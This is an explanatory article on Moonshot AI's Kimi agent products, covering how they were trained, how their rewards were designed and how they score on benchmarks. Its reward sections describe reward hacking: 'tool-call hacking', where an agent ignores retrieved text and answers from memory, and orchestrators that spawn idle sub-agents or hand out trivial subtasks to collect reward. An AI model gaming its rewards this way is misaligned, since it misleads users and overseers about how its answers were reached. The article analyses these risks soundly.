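# Moonshot AI's agent products: Kimi-Researcher, OK Computer and the Kimi coding tools

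## What is Kimi-Researcher, and how was it trained to work on its own?

Moonshot AI is a for-profit company in Beijing that makes the Kimi chatbot and its language models. AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer* gives the company's legal name as Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

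Since June 2025 Moonshot has sold agents as well as a chatbot. A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools. If a user asks which European cities have banned rental scooters, a plain chatbot answers from its training data. An agent can search, open a city council's page, find that the council later reversed its ban, search again, and write up the result after twenty steps.

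A tool call is a model's request to something outside it, such as a search engine, a browser or a terminal. A language model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls, returns the results and determines what needs permission.

Moonshot trained Kimi-Researcher by reinforcement learning. The explainer *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* describes this as a method in which the model tries things and rewards make successful behavior more common, without anyone showing it the right output. Moonshot's version is "end-to-end", meaning that one model trains on whole trajectories, the full records of its attempts, including every piece of reasoning, action and result. The model is rewarded for success at the task and doesn't follow a hand-written workflow.

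Moonshot also releases many of its models with open weights, files that anyone may download and run on their own machines under the terms of a licence. Those terms can limit commercial use. The licence of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, covers commercial use up to 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*.

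The main models behind the products came out in this order:

| Model | Announced | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 32 billion of them active at a time |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | Better office documents; sub-agents working in parallel |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Longer coding runs, more sub-agents |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion parameters; reads up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once |
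| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | K3 with much more reinforcement learning |

Moonshot AI released the original K2 in July 2025, according to the list of releases on its *Kimi K2.5* (2026) page, and the K2 technical report also dates from that month. *Introducing Kimi Agent*, a Moonshot AI help-centre page, instead gives K2's release date as 5 September 2025, which is the date of an updated version, K2-Instruct-0905. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI promised the weights by 4 November in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November.

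### How the agent works through a question

Kimi-Researcher is older than all of these. Moonshot announced it on 20 June 2025, three weeks before K2. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), it runs on an internal version of a Kimi k-series model and has three tools: an in-house search tool that runs queries in parallel, a text-based browser, and a tool that executes code. A run goes like this:

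1. The run begins in a state, s₀, which holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the tools, and the user's question.
2. From the current state sₜ the model writes a stretch of reasoning and then an action.
3. If the action is a tool call, the harness runs it and collects the result.
4. A context manager combines the old state, the new reasoning and the tool result into the next state, sₜ₊₁.
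5. The model reads sₜ₊₁ and the cycle repeats, until the action is "finish".

No script fixes how many searches to run, or in what order, or when to stop.

Kimi-Researcher's long runs depend on its context manager. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and web pages are long. Moonshot found that an agent that keeps everything can exceed the limit within 10 rounds. The manager keeps important information and drops documents the agent no longer needs, which extended single runs past 50 rounds. In an early ablation, a test that removes one component to measure its effect, a model trained with context management used 30% more rounds than one trained without it. Moonshot says the model with context management also gathered more information and performed better, but gives no score for the improvement, so the ablation is stronger evidence that context management lengthens runs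 than that it improves results.

Other groups have since worked on the same problem. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) distinguishes methods that summarize or edit a single history from those that, like K2.5's, divide the research among sub-agents with separate contexts. Larger context windows have also reduced some of the need for these methods. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, K3 scored 91.2 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, with its history compacted at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 with the full million-token window and no context management.

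### The case against scripts and demonstrations

Moonshot contrasted Kimi-Researcher's design with two older approaches. In a workflow, developers write prompts that assign roles to several agents and script how they work together. Moonshot argues that such prompts fit one version of a model, so developers must keep rewriting them as models and environments change. In imitation learning, the model learns to copy human demonstrations. Moonshot argues that good demonstrations take a lot of work to produce for tasks that run to dozens of steps on a changing web, and that they assume particular versions of the tools.

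*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Huawei, makes the same criticism of imitation and explains the cause. During training, the model always continues from a demonstrator's previous step, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, and in real use its errors compound. It also learns nothing from searches that return junk or sites that block access. According to the survey, most projects of this kind still start with a small set of demonstrations to teach the model the format of a tool call, then switch to reinforcement learning.

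These claims are plausible, but Moonshot supports them mostly with argument rather than experiments. A proper test would build agents from the same base model using each of the competing methods, then compare them on the same tasks. Moonshot's headline results instead compare the trained agent with its own starting point and with other companies' systems. Moonshot says in its notes that it excluded multi-agent workflows built on several frontier models, the design it criticizes first, because it was focusing on the model's capabilities. Testing whether a reinforcement-trained agent copes better when its tools change would require a separate experiment in which the tools are swapped after training.

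Moonshot later found a limit to this approach. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the company trained Agent Swarm, a feature in which an orchestrator hands parts of a task to sub-agents. Only the orchestrator is trained, and the sub-agents stay frozen. According to the report, this is because training all the agents at once is unstable and makes it hard to work out which of them earned the reward. This suggests that training everything together is poor general advice, though it isn't evidence against the training of Kimi-Researcher, which is a single model.

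### Tasks, answers and REINFORCE

Li and colleagues note that this kind of training needs only a question, a known answer and a reliable way to compare answers. Suitable questions were scarce, so Moonshot AI made its own. Some are tasks that are impossible or far slower without a particular tool. Others exercise reasoning. Among these, ThakiCloud's *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher*, an outside summary that embellishes in places, lists mathematics and code problems, along with hard searches that take several rounds of finding information and piecing it together.

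An automated pipeline generated and validated the question-answer pairs with little human work. It extracted a reference answer for each question and filtered out pairs that were ambiguous, trivial or wrong, since a wrong reference answer would reward the model for wrong work. It also applied pass@N checks, which normally means running a model N times on a question and discarding the question if the model solves it too easily. Li and colleagues describe one way other researchers make such questions hard, which is to start with a simple question and replace a name in it with an indirect description from the web, keeping the answer the same. Each replacement adds another thing to look up.

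The training algorithm is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992 and is simple as these things go. The model attempts a question and a grader scores the result. If the attempt succeeded, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make every choice along the way slightly more likely next time. In symbols:

change in weights ∝ Σᵢ Rᵢ · ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the model gave the action it took at step i, ∇ marks the direction of change in the weights that would raise that probability, and Rᵢ is the reward credited to the step. A pointless search during a successful run gets credit along with the search that found the answer, so it takes many runs for training to strengthen useful habits more than useless ones.

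ThakiCloud reports two precautions that kept training stable. Moonshot switched off the software that normally forces tool calls into a valid format, so that every attempt was generated purely from the model's probabilities. It also discarded some failed attempts, because learning from failures lowers the probabilities of the outputs in them, and too much of that can collapse the model's behavior into a few repeated patterns.

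Later research suggests that REINFORCE was a reasonable choice for training Kimi-Researcher. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compares REINFORCE with two more elaborate algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and uses REINFORCE in its final recipe. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that an algorithm closely related to REINFORCE learns from fewer samples than GRPO.

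### What the reward encourages, and what it misses

Moonshot AI trained Kimi-Researcher with outcome rewards, which depend on the final result. According to an automatically generated report on the company's website, the model was rewarded for matching the reference answer and penalized for making invalid tool calls or exceeding the limits on context and rounds. The report's figures are unreliable.

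Moonshot then adds a discount for length. In a correct run of T steps, step i earns

r × γ^(T − i)

where r is the outcome reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Moonshot's post gives no value for γ, so take 0.95 as an illustration, with r = 1. In a correct 10-step run the first step earns 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. In a correct 20-step run it earns 0.95¹⁹, about 0.38. The last step earns 1 in both. Averaged over all steps, the short run pays 0.80 per step and the long one 0.64.

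The discount encourages the model to reach correct answers in fewer steps. A quick wrong answer gains nothing from it, because it applies only to correct runs. But with γ at 0.95, one extra step to double-check an answer cuts the reward of every earlier step in a correct run by 5%. If the agent already has an 80% chance of being right, another check raises the expected reward for those earlier steps only if it lifts the chance above about 84% (0.80 ÷ 0.95).

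According to ThakiCloud, Moonshot highlighted two habits that the agent developed during training. It resolved conflicts between sources by revising its hypotheses, and it ran extra searches to verify answers even when questions looked easy. If the second habit is common, checking must have raised accuracy enough to justify the extra searches. But Moonshot picked these examples, so we can't tell from them how often the agent checks.

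Other developers treat the length of a run differently. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) sets γ to 1, so every earlier step gets full credit even when success comes late. *Long-MDR* (2026) has an AI judge score the answer between 0 and 1, then subtracts penalties for particular faults, such as stopping an unsuccessful run after very few tool calls.

The larger gap is that an outcome reward does not depend on how the agent got its answer. An agent can search, ignore the results, answer from memory, and still get the full reward. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) calls this tool-call hacking and describes two symptoms. The agent falls back on a narrow set of tools whatever the question, or its reasoning stops depending on the retrieved text, so its answer stays the same even when the text changes in a meaningful way. Search is more exposed to this than code, where a failure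 usually shows up as an error or a wrong value. The paper's remedy is to make the agent state at each step whether the last result was useful and cite the passage by number, and then to reward it for reacting when the cited evidence changes.

Ma and colleagues show the narrowing of tools in DeepResearcher, a different agent, so their work gives a reason to test Kimi-Researcher for it but doesn't show that it happens there. Moonshot's tool-dependent tasks offer some protection because the agent should rarely be able to answer them from memory alone, but it could still guess correctly or attach the wrong source to a right answer.

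### The results

Moonshot's main result comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions across academic subjects. The model scored 8.6% before reinforcement learning and 26.9% after. Both figures are pass@1, the share of questions answered correctly with one attempt each. With four attempts per question, at least one was right for 40.17% of questions. This gap matters because a user gets one report and can't tell whether it came from a good attempt.

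Moonshot attributes almost all of the 18.3-point rise to reinforcement learning. The two scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from better reasoning and how much from better use of a search engine, though both are useful in a research agent.

On xbench-DeepSearch, a test of multi-step searching, the agent scored 69%, averaged over four runs. Moonshot reports that this beat OpenAI's o3 with search tools. The test has fewer than 200 questions, so each one moves the score by more than half a point. OpenAI's o3-mini graded all of Kimi-Researcher's answers, while Moonshot took the competitors' scores from papers and leaderboards. Moonshot also warns that changes in the search engine can shift results. At launch, Li (2025), a reporter for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, wrote that the exam score put Kimi-Researcher ahead of OpenAI's Deep Research and level with Google's equivalent. Given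 how Moonshot assembled the comparison, a small lead is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

Kimi-Researcher's lead did not last. Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* that their agent ASearcher, also trained end to end, outperforms Kimi-Researcher. That result pools the answers of 16 parallel runs and adds a summarizing tool, so the comparison is hardly like for like. Moonshot's own general-purpose models have advanced further. The table draws on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card, the K3 card, and scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that Franzen (2026) reported for VentureBeat in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

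| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Researcher, June 2025 | 26.9% | Search, browser and code tools | Moonshot AI |
| K2.5 | 50.2% | With tools | Moonshot AI |
| K2.6 | 54.0% | With tools | Moonshot AI |
| K3 | 43.5% | Without tools | Moonshot AI |
| K3 | 56.0% | With tools | Moonshot AI |
| K3 | 47% | Artificial Analysis; tool access not stated | Franzen |
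| K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 52% | Artificial Analysis; tool access not stated | Franzen |

K3.1 Pro's 52% is nearly double the specialist agent's score from sixteen months earlier. The exact ratio is unreliable because K3's scores alone range from 43.5% to 56%, depending on who tests it and with what setup. Still, it is clear enough that a general model now does far better on this exam than the agent Moonshot built for research. Future scores will be even harder to compare because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index on 27 October with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

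### The product, and the promised models

Moonshot AI offers Kimi-Researcher to users as a feature called Deep Research, which opened in June 2025 as a small-scale test with a waiting list. In a session, as described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi Deep Research Overview*, the user types a question and Kimi replies with clarifying questions, which the user can answer or skip. The agent then works in the background, usually for 10 to 25 minutes, while the page lists its search terms, its reasoning and the web addresses it visits. An average task involves 23 reasoning steps, 74 search keywords and 206 web addresses, and the agent keeps the 3.2% of the content that it rates highest. One task uses about 5–10% of a month's credits on the Moderato subscription plan.

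The user gets a report and an interactive visual version of it. Reports average more than 10,000 Chinese characters and about 26 cited sources. Moonshot recommends the feature for work such as investment analysis and literature reviews, and advises against it for fiction, fortune-telling and filling in fixed templates.

A report like that is very different from the question-answer pairs used in training. Training an agent to match reference answers can teach it to find facts, but it gives no direct signal about whether a citation supports the sentence it is attached to. Moonshot's product partly makes up for this by letting users click a citation to open the source with the original passage highlighted. Li reported the company's pitch that traceable citations help users say goodbye to hallucinations, or invented facts, but readers still have to check the citations to catch them.

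Moonshot also said in June 2025 that it planned to release both the base model under Kimi-Researcher and the reinforcement-trained model "in the following months". It has done so at most partly. In July 2025 it released the weights of K2, in a base and an instruction-trained version, but it has not said that this base is the one under Kimi-Researcher. The *Kimi K2* announcement describes Researcher as a separate product, which readers could try for "an early look" at agentic abilities. As of December 2026 there is no sign that the trained Kimi-Researcher model has been publicly released, though the weights of the much stronger K3 and K3.1 Pro have been. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the test behind the 26.9% result on the original model, or give it altered search results to see whether its answers change.

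## What does OK Computer do with a task, and what followed it?

Kimi-Researcher answers questions with reports. OK Computer, the general agent that Moonshot launched three months later, also builds websites, spreadsheets and slide decks. Moonshot announced it in a social media post dated 25 September 2025, though the company's help centre gives the date as 26 September, perhaps because of the time difference with Beijing. At launch it ran on the K2 model. It has more than 20 tools, including a file system, a browser, a terminal, and generators for images and audio. It can take more steps and use more tokens than Kimi's ordinary chat, according to an October 2025 guide by Analytics Vidhya. Moonshot now calls the mode Kimi Agent.

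### From a spreadsheet to a website

Suppose the owner of a few shops uploads a year of sales figures and asks for a website showing which products sell best in each shop. Moonshot's help centre describes five stages, which for this request would look roughly like this:

1. The agent picks out the requirements and splits the job into subtasks: clean the figures, calculate totals, design the pages, build them, publish. It displays the plan and its progress.
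2. It opens the spreadsheet, writes a short program to add up the sales, and runs the program in the terminal. It may also browse for background or generate pictures for the pages.
3. It takes on roles as the work requires, such as data analyst, designer and front-end engineer.
4. The program crashes because one shop writes its dates differently. The agent reads the error message, changes the program and runs it again, without asking the user.
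5. The user gets a live website with a link to share, the code behind it, and a folder of the intermediate files.

The model chooses the order of the work and the tools, as in Kimi-Researcher.

The fourth stage works best for mistakes that produce an error message. If the agent reads 3/4 as 3 April when the shop meant 4 March, the program runs normally, so nothing prompts a retry, and the website shows the wrong monthly totals. Moonshot recommends the product to people with no coding background. They would struggle to find the mistake in the code, but they could compare a few totals with the original spreadsheet.

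### Launch claims and an early trial

The launch post advertised multi-page websites, designs for mobile screens, editable slides, and interactive dashboards made from up to a million rows of data. Moonshot supported these claims with demonstrations rather than benchmark scores. The help centre repeats the million-row figure, but the same entry says the agent "can support organizing 1,000 rows in Excel". The two figures could both be correct, because a program can total a million rows without the model reading them. Sorting customer complaints by topic, however, requires the model to read each one. A user with 50,000 rows can't tell which limit applies.

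In an early hands-on account, *Kimi's useless "OK Computer" agent*, the blogger Ludditus asked OK Computer to fix a desktop program that another AI tool had written. The agent said it was optimized for websites but could help, and offered to take the project as a ZIP file. The upload failed. The agent then suggested uploading the files one by one, but the free quota ran out at the fourth message, before any work had begun. A commenter also hit the quota quickly and couldn't find out how large it was.

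This user's experience shows that the agent could be wrong about its own interface, and that the free allowance was too small for at least some people to judge the product. It isn't evidence about the quality of the websites, because it comes from one user whose task was outside the product's main purpose.

Moonshot published scores for office work when it released K2.5 in January 2026. The *Kimi K2.5* announcement reports improvements over K2 Thinking of 59.3% on an internal test of office documents and 24.3% on an internal test of longer workflows, though the description attached to the chart on the same page gives 71.2% and 39.0%. On GDPval-AA, a test based on economically valuable work, K2.5 scored 41, behind GPT-5.2 at 48 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 45 but ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 35.

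### How K2 learned to use tools

Moonshot trained K2 to use tools before OK Computer existed. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company generated tens of thousands of training examples, largely by simulation.

Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models. It also generated more than 20,000 synthetic tools for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It made thousands of agents by combining different sets of tools with different system prompts, and gave each agent tasks with a rubric listing what success required. Language models simulated the users, and a simulator stood in for the tools. The simulator tracked what each call had changed and sometimes returned a partial failure. Another model checked the record of each attempt against the rubric, and Moonshot trained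 K2 on the ones that passed. For coding tasks, Moonshot also used real sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code.

This is imitation learning, which Moonshot had criticized a month earlier when presenting Kimi-Researcher. The new method addresses some of that criticism, because models can produce demonstrations far more cheaply than people can, and a model that practises with thousands of tools is less likely to depend on one version of any of them. But a simulated tool may behave more predictably than a real website, so K2 could learn habits that only work in the simulation. Moonshot acknowledges this weakness and gives it as the reason for the real sandboxes.

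Moonshot then trained K2 with reinforcement learning. Some tasks had answers that software could check, such as math problems with known solutions and programming problems with unit tests. Moonshot built software tasks from GitHub bug reports and proposed code changes. It also trained a judge model to detect sentences with factual claims that the text given to K2 did not support, and used its verdicts as a reward.

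Unit tests can't establish whether a piece of writing is good, so for open-ended tasks K2 compared pairs of its own responses against rubrics, and its preferences became the reward. Moonshot kept updating K2's grading with results from the checkable tasks, on the theory that a model that improves at recognizing correct solutions also improves at grading open-ended work. That seems plausible for reasoning but much less so for taste. A model that grades itself may also miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. For K2.5, Moonshot extended the approach with reward models that grade, among other things, the visual quality of what an agent makes. It used several alternative rubrics so that the agent couldn't score well by exploiting just one.

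The K2 report came out two months before OK Computer, so it can't fully describe how Moonshot trained the product. The AI Agent Index quotes Moonshot as saying it used end-to-end reinforcement learning to make K2 proficient with the 20-odd tools.

### Agent Swarm: training one agent to manage others

A single agent works through a task one step at a time, so a job with ten times as many items takes about ten times as long. Agent Swarm avoids this by running sub-agents in parallel. Each returns only relevant results, which keeps the orchestrator's context short. At launch, a swarm could have up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 tool calls. The feature was in beta, and users on the more expensive plans got free credits.

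The frozen sub-agents are copies of the model saved earlier in training. Training only the orchestrator helps because a run's result can be a poor measure of each sub-agent's work. If an orchestrator sends ten sub-agents to find the founding dates of ten companies and one returns the wrong date, the finished table is wrong and the run fails. Training all eleven agents on that result would discourage nine good searches. A successful run could also reward a sub-agent whose mistake happened not to matter, if all the agents were trained on it.

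The technical report *Kimi K2.5* explains that the sub-agents are frozen and that training treats their output as an observation, much like search engine results. The reward therefore changes only how the orchestrator divides the work, which sub-agents it gives the work to, and how it uses their answers. This makes credit assignment easier but doesn't solve it. The orchestrator can still lose reward because of a sub-agent's mistake, and it takes many runs to tell whether its plan was good. The sub-agents also don't learn anything from working in a swarm.

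The training reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the swarm did the task. Moonshot added r_parallel, a reward for creating sub-agents, because orchestrators tended to fall back on doing everything themselves, a failure it calls serial collapse. An orchestrator could exploit that reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that sub-agents complete. An orchestrator could presumably exploit r_finish too, by handing out trivial subtasks. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the result of the task counts.

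The training tasks also favored parallel work, although they included no instruction to work that way. Many required searching large numbers of independent sources or reading large numbers of long documents, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls.

Moonshot measures those limits in critical steps, an estimate of how long a run takes when some of its work happens at the same time. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of sub-agents. The total is

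critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

where S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number that sub-agent i takes. Only the slowest sub-agent in each stage counts.

Say the orchestrator takes 2 steps, one to hand out the work and one to combine the results, and the three subtasks take 10, 12 and 20 steps.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Critical steps |
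|---|---|---|
| One after another | 2 + 10 + 12 + 20 | 44 |
| All three in parallel | 2 + 20 | 22 |
| In parallel, with the 10-step task split in half | 2 + 20 | 22 |
| In parallel, with the 20-step task split in half | 2 + 12 | 14 |

Splitting the 10-step task saves no time because the job still can't finish until the 20-step task does. An orchestrator with a limited number of critical steps therefore benefits from finding the slowest part of the job and dividing it. However, all four arrangements involve 44 steps of work. Critical steps measure waiting time, so a swarm can score well while using as much computing power as a single agent, or more.

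### What the swarm gains

Moonshot reports in its announcement that Agent Swarm cut running time by 80% in internal evaluations. That would make it five times as fast, slightly more than the "up to 4.5x" given elsewhere on the same page. According to the technical report, on WideSearch, a test of gathering many pieces of information from many sources, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and the advantage grew as the target score rose. Such tasks divide easily, but a job in which every step depends on the one before would gain little.

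The swarm also got better results, though the size of the gain depends on the comparison:

| Test | Single K2.5 agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| BrowseComp, single agent clears its history when full | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Moonshot highlights the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp, but the single agent in that comparison had no context management, and any question on which it ran out of context counted as a failure. An agent that deletes its history and carries on gets within 3.5 points of the swarm. So most of the benefit on this test seems to come from not running out of context, which doesn't require a swarm. The swarm could also do much more work per question, with up to 15 steps for the orchestrator and 100 for each sub-agent. Moonshot designed the tasks in its in-house test to reward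 dividing the work, so a large gain there is unsurprising.

K2.6 raised the maximum to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps in April 2026. The larger swarm can work on more parts of a task at once, but if it used all its sub-agents and steps, each sub-agent would average about 13 steps, compared with 15 under K2.5.

### Agents that stay on and reach further

OK Computer and Agent Swarm work on a task and hand over the result. Moonshot's 2026 products also include agents that keep running and one that works on the user's own computer.

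| Product | Date | Where it runs | What it can touch | How long it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK Computer | September 2025 | Moonshot's cloud | Uploaded files, the web, a terminal, website hosting | Until it delivers the task |
| Kimi Claw | February 2026 | Moonshot's cloud | 40 GB of cloud storage, long-term memory, more than 5,000 community skills | Always on |
| Agent Swarm with K2.6 | April 2026 | Moonshot's cloud | The agent's tools, shared among up to 300 sub-agents | Up to about 4,000 steps |
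| Kimi Work | June 2026 | The user's computer | The user's own files and logged-in browser | Per task, plus dashboards that keep updating |
| Hosted Agents | November 2026 | Moonshot's cloud | Not specified at launch | Around the clock |

Kimi Claw is a hosted version of OpenClaw, a framework for agents that act without waiting for a message. Running OpenClaw normally requires setting up a server or another local environment, but a user can start Kimi Claw with one click in a browser, and the agent keeps working after the page is closed. Moonshot says K2.6 can operate on its own for up to five days in such frameworks. The skills come from ClawHub, a community library, so an agent's behavior can depend partly on material that neither Moonshot nor the user wrote.

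Kimi Work is a desktop app built on Kimi Code, Moonshot's coding tool, and its mistakes can do more harm than OK Computer's. If OK Computer misreads a spreadsheet, the user gets a bad website but still has the spreadsheet. An agent with access to the original files could overwrite them. In a logged-in browser, it could send a message or place an order, and the website would treat the action as the user's own.

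Longer tasks also needed different training. For K3, Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning on attempts up to a million tokens long, in sandboxes whose state persists. K2's training already paused very long attempts and resumed them in the next round, but for office work, pausing is only useful if the half-edited document is still there when the agent resumes. The practice tasks included work in imitation office apps, where mistakes don't damage real files. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* puts the number of sandboxes at 51 million.

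Moonshot AI advertises K3 as able to work on complex technical tasks, such as chip design, for longer and with less human oversight. The claim does not include a failure rate for these long runs.

Hosted Agents, launched on 5 November 2026, is for businesses and developers. Moonshot runs the harness as a cloud service, so customers don't have to build or maintain their own, according to a short notice from the Chinese financial news site Caijing, *月之暗面：KimiHostedAgents正式发布* (2026). The service supports long tasks and several agents working together. A business using it therefore relies on Moonshot for the harness's permission controls as well as for the model.

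## How do the Kimi coding tools work, and why do they fit into Claude Code?

Programmers can use Kimi models in Moonshot's own coding agent, Kimi Code, or in rival agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Moonshot's earlier coding projects include Kimi-Dev, an open model with 72 billion parameters. Given a bug report and a program's code, it produces a patch, a set of changes intended to fix the bug.

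A model can do this job in two ways. In a fixed workflow, developers set the steps, such as finding the faulty file, editing it and writing a test, and the model answers one question at each step. An agent chooses its own steps. It might run the program first, read three files, try an edit, see a test fail and go back to reading.

Agents are more flexible than workflows but harder to train, because the reward often comes only after dozens of steps. The steps of a workflow are easier to train because software can check the answers one at a time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kimi-Dev* that developers can combine the two by having a model practise on the fixed steps first, then use the same skills as an agent. When Moonshot launched Kimi-Researcher, it criticized the use of workflows to run a finished product, but here the workflow is a training exercise.

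### How Moonshot trained Kimi-Dev

The model learns two roles. As BugFixer it writes patches, and as TestWriter it writes tests that reproduce the bug. A good test fails on the broken program and passes once the bug is fixed.

**Mid-training** comes between a model's general training and its training on specific tasks. Moonshot trained Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model, on about 150 billion tokens drawn from millions of GitHub bug reports and code changes. About 50 billion of these were real changes rewritten in the format of the workflow, and 20 billion were sequences of changes by human developers. Another 20 billion were synthetic examples of reasoning and agent behavior, which Moonshot repeated four times. Scores rose as the data grew from 50 to 100 to 150 billion tokens.

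**The cold start** trained the model to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 model performed both roles on a set of practice bugs, and Kimi-Dev learned to imitate R1's reasoning.

**Reinforcement learning** covered only the editing step, because the model was already good at finding the right files. A patch scored 1 if it passed all the real tests for the bug and 0 otherwise. The algorithm is a relative of REINFORCE that compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, the average is 0.3, so each success counts as 0.7 and each failure as −0.3. If all ten fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing. Moonshot therefore set aside problems that the model failed in all 16 attempts, and brought them back once the model had improved.

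**Self-play** happens when the model is in use. Kimi-Dev writes 40 candidate patches and 40 candidate tests for the same bug. The system discards tests that don't fail on the original program, then runs every patch against every remaining test. Patch i gets the score

Sᵢ = Σⱼ FP(i,j) / Σⱼ F(j) + Σⱼ PP(i,j) / Σⱼ P(j)

F(j) is the number of checks in test file j that fail before the patch, and FP(i,j) is how many of those pass after it. P(j) is the number that pass before the patch, and PP(i,j) is how many of those still pass after it. The first fraction rewards fixing the bug, and the second rewards not breaking anything else.

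Say there are 10 failing checks and 50 passing ones. Patch A fixes 8 of the 10 and breaks nothing, so it scores 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. Patch B fixes all 10 but breaks 15 of the 50 that passed, so it scores 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7. The system submits patch A.

The weakness is that one model writes both the patches and the tests, so if it misunderstands the bug report, its tests can favor a patch with the same misunderstanding. Yang and colleagues found that self-play picked a correct patch less often than the real tests would have, so some correct patches went unused.

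### Two scores that measure different things

Moonshot tested Kimi-Dev on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from GitHub. The model has no access to the tests that determine whether its patch works.

| Setup | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Workflow, one patch and one test | 48.0% |
| Workflow, best of 40 patches, chosen with 40 tests | 60.4% |
| Agent, one attempt (pass@1) | 48.6% |

The 60.4% score was the best for any workflow system at the time, but it took 40 patches per bug. The agent got one attempt of up to 100 turns, after extra training on 5,016 trajectories of another agent fixing bugs. So the two scores don't show that the workflow is better. With one patch and one test, the workflow does about as well as the agent. With more attempts, the agent does better. It fixed 74.0% of the bugs at least once in 10 tries, while the workflow needed 30 tries to reach 73.8%.

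The extra trajectories came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Researchers on a separate project, SWE-smith, had recorded and published them. The agent version of Kimi-Dev therefore learned partly from Claude's outputs, as the paper states. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and the cold start with DeepSeek's R1 is another example.

The workflow practice did carry over. The fully trained Kimi-Dev needed about 8 million tokens of agent trajectories to match what plain Qwen achieved with about 400 million, or 48 times as many. It also kept making progress beyond 70 turns, while plain Qwen levelled off at around 50. The method doesn't reduce the total amount of training, since mid-training alone used 150 billion tokens. Mid-training seems to account for much of the benefit, because a model with only mid-training adapted about as well as the finished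 one when both had 200 or more trajectories to learn from.

### A rival recipe and a worn-out test

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes an agent that scored 58.5% on the same test, ten points above Kimi-Dev, with less than half as much mid-training data. Both started from the same Qwen model and ran in the same harness. Each example in daVinci-Dev's data combines the bug report, the relevant files and the edits, while Kimi-Dev's data splits finding the file and editing it into separate exercises.

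However, the two models also learned from different agent trajectories. The daVinci team used a larger set, recorded from the model GLM-4.6 working in real software projects. The paper's results make it possible to separate the two effects:

| Starting model | Fine-tuned on the SWE-smith trajectories | Fine-tuned on the GLM-4.6 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen 2.5-72B | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Kimi-Dev | 48.6% | 56.2% |
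| daVinci-Dev, without trajectories in mid-training | 46.4% | 58.2% |

Most of the ten-point gap disappears when Kimi-Dev is trained on the newer trajectories. Kimi-Dev also loses its advantage over plain Qwen, which does slightly better without any of Moonshot's training. The recipe seems to help a lot when good demonstrations are scarce but very little when they are plentiful. However, the daVinci team had to start from the finished Kimi-Dev, because Moonshot hadn't released the version from before reinforcement learning. That last stage may have tied the model too closely to the workflow's format, a problem Yang and colleagues noticed when they tried the model as an agent without further training.

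OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found that 59.4% were flawed. One test, for example, requires a function name that the bug report doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

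The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can inflate its rivals' scores. But OpenAI's evidence counts against its own model too, and the problems are public, so others can check the audit.

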